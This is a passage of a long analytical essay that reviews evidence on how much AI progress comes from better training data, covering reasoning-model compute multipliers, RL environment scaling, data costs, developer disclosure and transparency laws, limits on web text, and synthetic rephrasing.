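In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

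On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, this gave a multiplier of about 9x. Across several reasoning models and two mathematics tests, the central estimate was around 10x, with a range of roughly 1x to 100x. But Ho and Berg think the extra training added less than 20% to training compute.

Ho and Berg describe the gain as algorithmic, but o1 differed from GPT-4o in its training problems, its training method and the length of its answers. Their 10x estimate covers all three together. It also depends on guesses about which older model each reasoning model started from, and it comes from tests with easily checked answers, where this kind of training works best. About 10% of the benchmarks they looked at showed essentially no improvement.

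Ho and Berg separated the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer answers using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Under that assumption, each factor accounted for roughly half of the gain.

### Are the gains just from longer answers?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this split overstates the effect of training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he fitted a line to the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and extended it to the length of the older model's answers. He treated the gap between the two models' scores at that length as the effect of training alone.

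| Test | Gain at equal answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The difference matters because developers pay for training once but pay for longer answers every time someone uses the model. On MATH level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens.

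However, longer answers are a separate explanation from data only if they would have helped without the training. Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of them. His percentages count the training first and the longer answers last, and as with data and architecture, the order matters. If the older model would have gained nothing from writing more, the Shapley average for MATH level 5 credits training with ½ × (6 + 34) = 20 of the 34 points, or 59% instead of 18%. The more the older model could have gained from longer answers, the closer the result is to Ord's.

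In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics contest, using 100 times the compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. He calculates that getting the same rise from reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the training compute. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better methods and environments have probably improved the returns from reinforcement learning since then.

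Epoch AI also points out that newer models can reach the same score with much shorter answers. To get about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Longer answers can't explain that improvement, but a larger model, better pretraining or better post-training could.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a different objection, that a rise in tokens may only mean models are completing bigger tasks, which also take people longer. It proposes attributing a gain to inference scaling only when the model's cost rises relative to a person's cost for the same task. Its author suspects that most progress in 2025 did not meet this test, but this is a conjecture, since the post illustrates the argument with invented numbers.

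### Changing the data and keeping the method

*OpenDataArena* (2025), a project at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares more than 120 public post-training datasets. The team fine-tunes the same base model on one dataset at a time, with the same settings, and tests each fine-tuned model on 22 benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the average mathematics score rose from about 35 for datasets released in 2023 to about 56 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Code scores fluctuated without lasting improvement.

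Because nothing else changed, the 21-point rise in mathematics is data progress in the strict sense. But many of the newer datasets contain solutions written by stronger models, so part of the rise is distillation. The team also found that datasets with longer answers tended to be more valuable, especially in mathematics. Some of the gain may therefore come from teaching the model to write more, in which case Ord's point about compute per answer applies here too. Test questions from Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench, two of the project's own benchmarks, had also leaked into two datasets that the team traced.

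He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied environments directly. They varied three quantities over a 32-fold range, one at a time: the number of different environments, the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task in each environment. They took the negative logarithm of the success rate as the loss, L, and fitted this formula:

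L = K × D^−α + L∞

D is the quantity they varied, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, the results were:

| What increases | α | Fall in reducible loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Different environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and task type that the team tried. Environments helped most when they came from different sources. On software tasks, when the team drew its 64 environments from eight code projects instead of one, success on unfamiliar projects rose from 18.0% to 26.1%.

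When He and colleagues divided the budget according to these results, they needed only about 60% of the compute to match the performance they got by spending mostly on repeated attempts, the usual practice. That is a compute multiplier of 1.7x. But it compares two ways of spending a budget today, not old environments with new ones, so it doesn't measure the rate of data progress. The largest budget was also only about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a leading model.

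Other experiments suggest that variety matters more than volume. *RLVE* (2025) reports that models did better on unfamiliar environments as the number used in training rose from 1 to 256. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of problems can't explain the weaker results with fewer environments. In *CoRT* (2025), going from 1,000 training problems to 20,000 of similar difficulty and subject matter did not improve the best result.

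As in pretraining, it matters how closely the training data matches the test. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) studied abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some evidence. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on abductive reasoning problems scored 49.9 on average, against 43.2 when the same model was trained on general reasoning problems with the same method and budget.

### Changing the method and keeping the data

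The reverse experiments also show gains. *RLP* (2025) applies reinforcement learning during pretraining. Trained on the same 1 billion tokens, it beat ordinary continued pretraining by an average of 8% when the data was reasoning text and by 5% when it was a general mix.

Epoch AI cites a study of reinforcement learning in which an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute. If GRPO needs 100 times the compute to achieve some improvement, a method that gains twice as much per tenfold increase needs only 10 times. The study used far less compute than OpenAI used for its reasoning models, so the advantage may be different at OpenAI's scale.

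No public estimate seems to divide the gains from post-training between data and method. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) calls attribution "the central unresolved question" and notes that the value of training data depends on the grader, the base model, the optimizer and the compute spent per answer. To separate the two, researchers would need to pair old and new training methods with old and new environments, as Patel and Han paired recipes with corpora.

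Expert-written data is even harder to assess. *OpenDataArena* finds that most open datasets rework existing ones or copy the output of stronger models, and that entirely new material is scarce. The examples and tasks that leading developers commission from doctors, lawyers or engineers are mostly private, so the open experiments provide little evidence of how much they add.

### What developers pay

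Spending gives some indirect evidence. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, puts the revenue of Surge, one of the main data suppliers, at over $1 billion as of August 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected at about $19 billion for 2026, roughly twenty times what Anthropic had discussed spending on environments, although OpenAI is the larger company.

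As of early 2026, prices for individual items vary widely. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One person told Barber and Denain that a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000.

The compute for training on a task may cost as much as the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize sells environments and wants buyers to pay for better ones, and its figure of 500,000 tokens was a projection for a year ahead.

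These sums show that developers expect environments to be worth the money, but they don't measure the share of progress that environments produce. The price of a task depends largely on how long skilled people take to write and check it. A training method can have a large effect and cost almost nothing to adopt once published. Compute is also a recurring cost, whereas a developer can buy an environment once and reuse it for later models.

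Some of the money spent on training environments doesn't make models more capable. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared rights, and the extra money pays for keeping it from competitors. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the website copies for sale are too buggy to be useful.

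## What can outsiders conclude when developers keep their data secret?

Developers of leading models don't publish their training data or say much about how they prepared it. Outsiders therefore either experiment on public datasets, which may be worse than the private ones, or compare finished models without seeing the data used to train them. Developers disclose less than they used to, and new laws in the EU and California don't require them to disclose the facts needed to estimate data's effect.

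### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has scored AI companies since 2023 on 100 questions about what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 41 points for 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Training data is one of the topics companies disclose least about. No company adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses, so outsiders can't tell how much of a score comes from the model having seen test material during training.

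Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points, including Meta, which lost 29, and OpenAI, which lost 14. The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change, because the team made several questions stricter and added some low-scoring companies, such as xAI with 14 points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

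*What Carries Forward?* avoids the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 questions about pretraining to 41 releases. It compares each release's score with that of the previous release in the same family. The score fell in 11 of these 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. All 41 releases have downloadable weights, so the comparison leaves out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

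Meta's Llama family shows why a total score can mislead.

| Release | Total (out of 24) | Where the data came from (out of 7) | How Meta processed it (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

For Llama 1, Meta named its sources and gave the share of training text from each. Outsiders used this information to build an approximate copy, the public collection RedPajama. For Llama 3.1, Meta described its filtering in detail but gave shares only for broad categories such as code, so outsiders could not rebuild the collection.

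The disclosure scores of Microsoft's Phi models, the standard example of progress through better data, rose from 5 points to 9, then fell to 7 and 3. Of the 27 releases that offer weights but little else, 23 disclose the size of the training set, but none meets the requirement for a breakdown by subject. The requirements are strict, so a release can score zero on a question despite disclosing part of the answer. Even so, outsiders usually know how much text a model was trained on but seldom know what kind.

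### Why they disclose so little

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of its training data. A rival could copy a good data recipe cheaply, and so could someone who wanted to build a dangerous model. Observers add that a list of sources is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue over copyright, a reason developers have less cause to mention. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit, brought by authors.

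Outsiders can't conclude from this secrecy that data matters more than model design, because some companies hide both. Stanford CRFM also found that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model there to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires this summary to cover every stage from pretraining to post-training. Developers have to name large public datasets, describe what they collected from the web, and list the top 10% of websites by amount of content collected, though small companies can list fewer.

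They must also name any publicly available models that generated synthetic data for them. This could help researchers, because developers often don't say which models they distilled. But the name doesn't show how much of the training text that model generated.

The template doesn't require the exact mix of sources. Developers give the total amount of each type of data, such as text or images, only by choosing one of three very broad ranges. The Commission left out the details of curation to protect trade secrets. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and for that a writer needs to know whether a developer trained a model on her website, but not how much the website improved the model.

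California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also requires fairly general information. According to the legal research group LawAI, developers must describe the sources and characteristics of their data, explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and give the datasets' approximate size, which can be a range. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that the law sets no specific penalty.

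### What developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published training data disclosures by California's deadline. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and lacking details of particular datasets. xAI sued instead, arguing that the law is unconstitutional. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, said in mid-2026 on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected an appeals court to rule later that year.

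The EU began requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data in August 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported in March 2026 that the leading developers had published none. Many summaries appeared only as enforcement approached. In August 2026, the EU gained the power to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

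*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, reports that no developer's summary named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which of its dated versions they used. Some wording was so vague that a reader couldn't tell whether the company had done anything. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content.

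A later version of the group's tracker, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to lack one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The best grades go to small open developers such as Pleias. The grades reflect how well a summary meets the legal requirements, so even an A+ summary may not help anyone estimate the effect of data.

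### Why a list of sources isn't enough

Even if every developer filled in the EU template perfectly, its list of sources would not show how much they gained from extracting and selecting web pages well. C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline all consist of pages from Common Crawl, so three developers who each followed a different one of these recipes could truthfully name the same main source. But in the DataComp-LM tests, DCLM-Baseline's lead over C4 was equivalent to using very roughly 2.7 to 4.4 times as much compute, and it came entirely from how people extracted and selected the pages.

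If developers disclosed token counts and how many times the model read each source, outsiders could distinguish a larger training run from a better dataset. If they disclosed each source's share of the training data, outsiders could build a rough copy of the dataset, as happened with Llama 1. A description of the filters would make the copy more accurate, and if developers released the filtering program, outsiders could run it on public pages.

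The most useful disclosure would be the results of ablations, in which a developer trains the same model on an old dataset and a new one. These give a compute multiplier directly and reveal very little about the data. A company could report that this year's dataset halves the compute needed compared with last year's without naming any sources. To be useful, the report would have to include the tests, the compute budget and the model size. Developers must already be running many such comparisons to choose their filters, but neither law requires them to disclose the results.

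### How public data can mislead

One commenter estimated that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, was about ten times as efficient on HellaSwag as two open model families from 2023. That estimate may even be too low, because DeepMind divided Gopher's compute between parameters and tokens in a way that researchers later found wasteful.

If better data explains the difference, DeepMind had the gain at least two years before open developers did, and someone who tracked only public datasets would have dated it too late. In the experiment that Patel and Han describe in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, The Pile, which both open families used, did worse than OpenWebText, which dates from 2019. Public data seems to have become worse at about the time when DeepMind may have been well ahead.

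DeepMind never released Gopher's training text, but it published the proportion that came from each source. About 27% of the text used to train Gopher came from a collection of 4 million books, and another 10% came from news. Steven Byrnes used those figures to suggest books and news as a reason for Gopher's advantage, but nobody outside DeepMind could test the idea by training another model on the same text.

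Late dating matters less for the long-run rate of progress than one might expect. If private data is always three times as good as public data, both improve at the same rate. The estimate goes wrong when the lead changes. Patel and Han found that public data improved 12-fold between 2019 and 2025. The leads in this table are invented, but they show how the private gain could differ:

| Private lead in 2019 | Private lead in 2025 | Gain from private data | Gain per year |
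|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 12x | 1.51x |
| None | 3x | 36x | 1.82x |
| 3x | None | 4x | 1.26x |

For OpenAI, at least, the second row looks more likely than the third. OpenWebText imitates the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so OpenAI's data can't have been much better than OpenWebText in 2019. If OpenAI's pretraining data is now much better than UltraFineWeb, Patel and Han's rate is too low for OpenAI, but outsiders can't see whether it is better or by how much.

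Statistical studies include private models but don't measure the effect of private data separately. The regression by Mertens and colleagues has a term for each developer, and a lasting data advantage becomes part of that term. An improvement partway through the period is harder to trace. Suppose a company's new dataset makes its later models 3x more efficient, and half of its models came out before the change. The developer term is an average, so it rises by about 1.7x (the square root of 3). The earlier models then fall about 1.7x below it and the later models about 1.7x above it, and the regression doesn't explain the difference.

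The differences between models that the regression leaves unexplained are larger in mathematics than in general knowledge. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile use compute 186 times as efficiently as those at the 10th on a hard mathematics test, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers aimed specifically at mathematics. Those developers could have used better data or different training, but the regression cannot show which.

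### Does fast catching-up show that data matters most?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel tries to infer the role of data from how quickly rivals catch up. He cites an Epoch AI finding that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that catching up would be harder if training tricks drove most of the progress, because rivals can use a leader's public service to copy data but not the tricks.

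There is good evidence that developers can copy abilities from a leading model by training on its output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that people have transferred much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models using around 4 billion tokens. It estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI thinks that training on a leader's output can probably cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, though the evidence is patchy. It doubts that the saving reaches 10x. A developer that wants strong reasoning on many kinds of tasks probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

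But rivals catching up quickly by training on a leading model's answers shows only that capabilities are easy to pass on, not how the leader got them. A model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its size, architecture and training method. If a company took the lead purely because of a secret optimizer, with the same data as everyone else, rivals could still catch up by training on its model's better answers, without ever learning about the optimizer.

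Training methods also spread more easily than Patel suggests. DeepSeek and other open developers publish many of theirs, and researchers take knowledge with them when they change employers, as some did when they moved from OpenAI to Mistral. Rivals can also work out a method once they know it is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, several companies had their own reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute. OpenAI had hidden o1's full chains of reasoning, so rivals couldn't train on them.

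Another explanation, more favourable to Patel, is that developers share suppliers. They can buy much the same expert-written data and training environments from companies such as Surge and Mercor, unless a rival has paid extra for exclusive rights. Progress could then come mostly from data and still spread quickly without anyone copying a model's answers.

Rivals may also find the same data improvements independently. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who considers the move from OpenWebText to FineWeb closer to an algorithmic improvement. His reason is that a developer can find such gains by running experiments on GPUs, without human experts writing anything. If he is right, a secret filter and a secret optimizer should be about equally hard to rediscover, so outsiders can't use the speed at which rivals catch up to work out which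 one mattered.

Followers may not be catching up at all. Epoch AI describes open models as trailing closed ones by a roughly constant lag, and guesses that the capability gap between US and Chinese companies has stayed about the same because the compute gap has too. Followers that buy more chips every year can stay a few months behind even if they copy very little.

A better test would compare how long rivals take to match models that anyone can use with how long they take to match models available only to a few selected customers. If the restricted models take much longer to match, copying a model's answers is probably an important part of how rivals catch up. If both kinds take equally long, published methods, staff moves, shared suppliers and growing compute are better explanations. This test would show only how capabilities spread. Finding out what produced them would still require ablations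 from the developers.

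## Can better data keep producing gains?

Patel and Han found that better public text cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of about 1.5 each year from 2019 to 2025. Whether that can continue depends on how people got the gains. A better filter raises performance once, and later models keep that gain, but further gains require another improvement. Selecting from a fixed stock of text must eventually stop yielding improvements, because no filter can beat the best possible subset, while making new text has no such obvious limit.

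Nobody knows how much more perfect selection from today's web would add, but suppose it were another 4x. At 1.51x a year, developers would reach that limit in about 3.4 years (ln 4 / ln 1.51). Models would keep the 4x gain, but selection would add nothing after that.

### How much text there is to select from

Patel and Han mostly compared corpora selected from Common Crawl, and they describe this kind of progress as using up a finite stock. The DataComp-LM pool, taken from all of Common Crawl before 2023, holds 240 trillion tokens. The best 10% would be 24 trillion tokens, fewer than the 36 trillion Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

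In practice, much less survives, because Li and colleagues kept the top 10% only after other filters had removed most of the pool. They ended up with 3.8 trillion tokens. Removing all near-duplicates leaves about 1 trillion, and a training run as long as Qwen3's would have to go through that text 36 times. A developer who filters this strictly and trains for this long therefore has to repeat text or find more. Alibaba also used other languages and synthetic text, so Qwen3 doesn't show that the web has run out.

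### Forecasts of when text runs out

Epoch AI has tried to estimate when developers will have used all the public text that people have written. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2022 Epoch estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and forecast that developers would finish using it in 2024. A 2024 Fox News report gives the forecast date as 2026. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so datasets did pass 10 trillion at about the earlier date, but there turned out to be much more usable text than Epoch had estimated.

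Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of the stock of usable text for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock about 5 times larger. Models could also train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied the estimate by another 2 to 5. The new estimate is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expect developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval).

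The date depends heavily on overtraining. With r training tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with C FLOP needs this many tokens:

D = √(rC/6)

Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a run needs about 41 trillion tokens at the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and about 130 trillion at a ratio of 200, which is roughly what Meta used for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The largest runs could already exceed the low end of the estimated stock, though not the central estimate. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because developers keep their token counts secret.

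The web is still growing, but more slowly than training datasets. Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). That is 12% to 20% a year, and some of the additions are new copies of old pages. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Epoch AI's director said online data was growing about 7% a year and training datasets 200%. If datasets kept tripling every year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in 2025, they would pass 300 trillion in about two years. Online data would grow only about 15% in that time at 7% a year.

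Running out of text would not stop progress at once. Developers could keep the dataset fixed and make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to those from up to 100 times more compute before levelling off. They expect developers to find other ways to improve models, such as synthetic data, because scarcity would attract investment. But in 2024 they thought synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding.

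### Reading the same text again

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how quickly repeated text loses its value. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes and compared them with models that had read fresh text once. They define the value of a repeated token as:

value = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U is the number of distinct tokens, D is the total including repeats, and U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss in a single pass. The value is 1 if repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones and 0 if they add nothing.

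A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text. The average value of all the repeats fell to half after about this many passes:

R = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This comes to between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300, so overtrained models tolerate more repetition. If each repeated pass is worth half as much as the first on average, five passes over U tokens are worth U + ½ × 4U = 3U, and ten are worth 5.5U. Repetition multiplies the stock by roughly 3 to 5, close to the factor that Villalobos and colleagues already included in their estimate of 300 trillion tokens.

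After that, repetition can do harm. Chai and Xiong predict that 500 million distinct tokens give the lowest loss when a model of 164 million parameters is trained on them for 5.3 passes. Within the range they tested, using more compute for a larger model or more passes raises the loss. They used only one training recipe, and stronger safeguards against memorisation might move that limit. The Allen Institute for AI caps repetition at 4 to 7 passes for OLMo 3, whereas Microsoft reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text for Phi-4, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026).

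### Making new text from old

The most common way to make synthetic pretraining text is rephrasing, in which a language model rewrites an existing page in different words or another format. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) uses prompts to turn pages into lists of questions and answers, tables, tutorials, or mathematical word problems with solutions. The new version should contain the same facts, but some may go missing. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), encyclopedia articles that a model wrote from web pages averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the original pages.

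A model can also write text from scratch, such as a textbook chapter on a given topic. It can draw only on its own knowledge, so this is a form of distillation, and its mistakes go into the training data.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by training more than 1,000 models. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web pages. A mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when there was a lot of training data. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Textbook-style text alone gave a notably higher loss on many kinds of text.

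The speed-up doesn't include the compute used to generate the text. Using the team's 7-billion-parameter generator to supply a third of the text for a single 3-billion-parameter model adds about 52% to the training compute. That would reduce a 5–10x gain to about 3.3–6.6x.

Kang and colleagues also looked for model collapse, in which models that train on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare facts and unusual kinds of writing. They saw no sign of it with rephrased text, but mixtures that included textbook-style text showed patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. The result for rephrased text is only partly reassuring, because they tested only one round of generation and training, and the main worry about collapse concerns many rounds.

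### Learning to write from the corpus itself

If the rewriting model was trained on more text than the model it helps to train, some of the gain may come from its extra knowledge. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training the rewriting model on the same corpus as the model it helps. They found pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it, and trained a model to write the second document from the first. They then gave that model documents from the corpus and had it write new, related ones. Given a page about coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay on espresso machines.

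The study compared three models at each scale, all trained on the same total number of tokens. One was trained on a small corpus repeated 20 times, another on that corpus combined with the synthetic documents, and the third, called the oracle, on far more fresh text. Scores are averages over six question-answering tests.

| Model size | Distinct real tokens | Total tokens | Score with repetition | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from fresh text | Share recovered |
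|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 10 billion | 200 billion | 47.7 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 42% |
| 3 billion | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 55.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 48% |
| 6 billion | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 58.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 58% |

So synthetic text recovered about half of what extra fresh text would have given. It did less well on perplexity on held-out web pages, recovering about 52% in the first row but only 17% and 29% in the others. The repetition model was also not hard to beat, because it made twenty passes over its data, well beyond the point at which Chai and Xiong found that repeats lose half their value. And the comparison matches only the tokens used in training, leaving out the compute needed to generate the synthetic text. In the first row, generating the 75 billion synthetic tokens would add about 25% to the compute.

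The model writing the synthetic documents made fewer factual errors at larger scales. Errors appeared in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the first row, 8.7% in the second and 6.5% in the third, compared with 1.8% of real documents. Better models may therefore be able to get more out of the same corpus, which would let gains continue for a while without new human text.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested something similar by updating the rewriter during training. They gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. Whenever a model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriter to produce faithful versions of whatever the model had not yet learned. Training this way was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as plain repetition was. They conclude that web text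 is "underutilized rather than exhausted". But the gains stopped after three rounds, so this method seems to have a limit too. The rewriter also started from a model that had been trained on far more text than the small corpus, so its rewrites may have included some outside knowledge despite the reward for faithfulness.

### Rewriting compared with repetition

Patel and Han ended their essay by asking how much better it is to expand a small, good corpus with synthetic text than to train on it several times. A month later, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) partly answered this in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. Their compute totals include the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

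The strictest test used only 5 billion tokens of web text and a rewriter the same size as the model being trained. The rewriter learned from the same 5 billion tokens, plus 1,000 examples of rewriting from a stronger model. With real text alone, training for more than about three passes made the final loss worse. Adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run without them at every model size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with a budget of three passes to 71% with a budget of 24. But on question-answering tests, repeating the real text worked slightly better than adding rewrites for budgets of up to six passes. The totals also leave out the compute used to train the rewriter.

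The team also tested rewriting with plenty of real text and an outside rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. At the larger budget, rewrites lowered the average loss on 16 sources of text from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. A third of that improvement came from one source, computer code, and none came from C4's ordinary web pages. The real corpus contained little code, and the rewriter had trained on a lot of it, so much of the gain looks like distillation.

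Even so, the new model had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute, so the rewriter's ability doesn't strictly limit the new model's. Rewriting helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM-Baseline instead of FineWeb-Edu, which fits BeyondWeb's smaller multiplier over a better baseline. The gains from filtering and rewriting seem to overlap, so a developer can't count on getting both in full.

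### Paying for data that doesn't exist yet

Rewriting can help a model learn what a corpus contains, but it can't reliably add facts or skills that neither the corpus nor the rewriter has. Those have to come from other sources, such as experts or environments that check a model's attempts. Beren Millidge and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, disagree about how far this can go.

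In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge compares paid-for training examples and environments to the expert systems of the 1980s, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. He thinks needing so much custom-made material is a sign that models still lack an essential ability to learn. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. He now expects human-level AI somewhat later than before, and he expects the easy gains from data to slow.

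Kokotajlo proposed the opposite hypothesis in a comment on the essay. Developers find a valuable skill that their models lack, build data and environments to teach it, include them in the next training run, then repeat with another skill. He thinks this could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models never learn as efficiently as people. The process may also get cheaper, since AI systems already help write the code for it. Models also generalize to some extent. He cites Anthropic's Claude, which got better at playing Pokémon without, he says, having trained on it. If each new skill needs less training than the last, models might eventually learn new tasks from a few examples, as people do.

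Kokotajlo said he didn't know which hypothesis was closer to the truth, but he gave substantial weight to his own. The person who had reposted the essay thought Kokotajlo's hypothesis was less likely than they had a year earlier. Part of the reason was that a real project is more than a collection of separate tasks, so a model could learn each task in an office and still be unable to run the office.

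The two also differ over what kind of data is scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes a shortage of quantity, such as too few coding environments at the current difficulty, from a shortage of quality, meaning too few examples of the same skills at a higher level. Kokotajlo's process looks well suited to a shortage of quantity, because models can help produce more tasks like the existing ones, but producing harder tasks may still take scarce experts. Forethought expects data shortages to slow very rapid AI progress but not prevent it.

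Expensive examples may remain useful through more repetitions than web pages. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, with equal compute, fine-tuning repeatedly on a small set of long worked solutions can beat training once on a larger set. But a sudden jump from better reinforcement learning environments seems doubtful. Some people argue that developers have so far scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments and will see a big improvement once they buy good ones, but Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* describes such an improvement as unlikely.

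### Which improvements are easy to automate

Many past improvements in pretraining data came from experiments, and Ryan Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could run such experiments. They would propose a filter, train a model on the filtered text, test the model, and keep the filter if the score rises.

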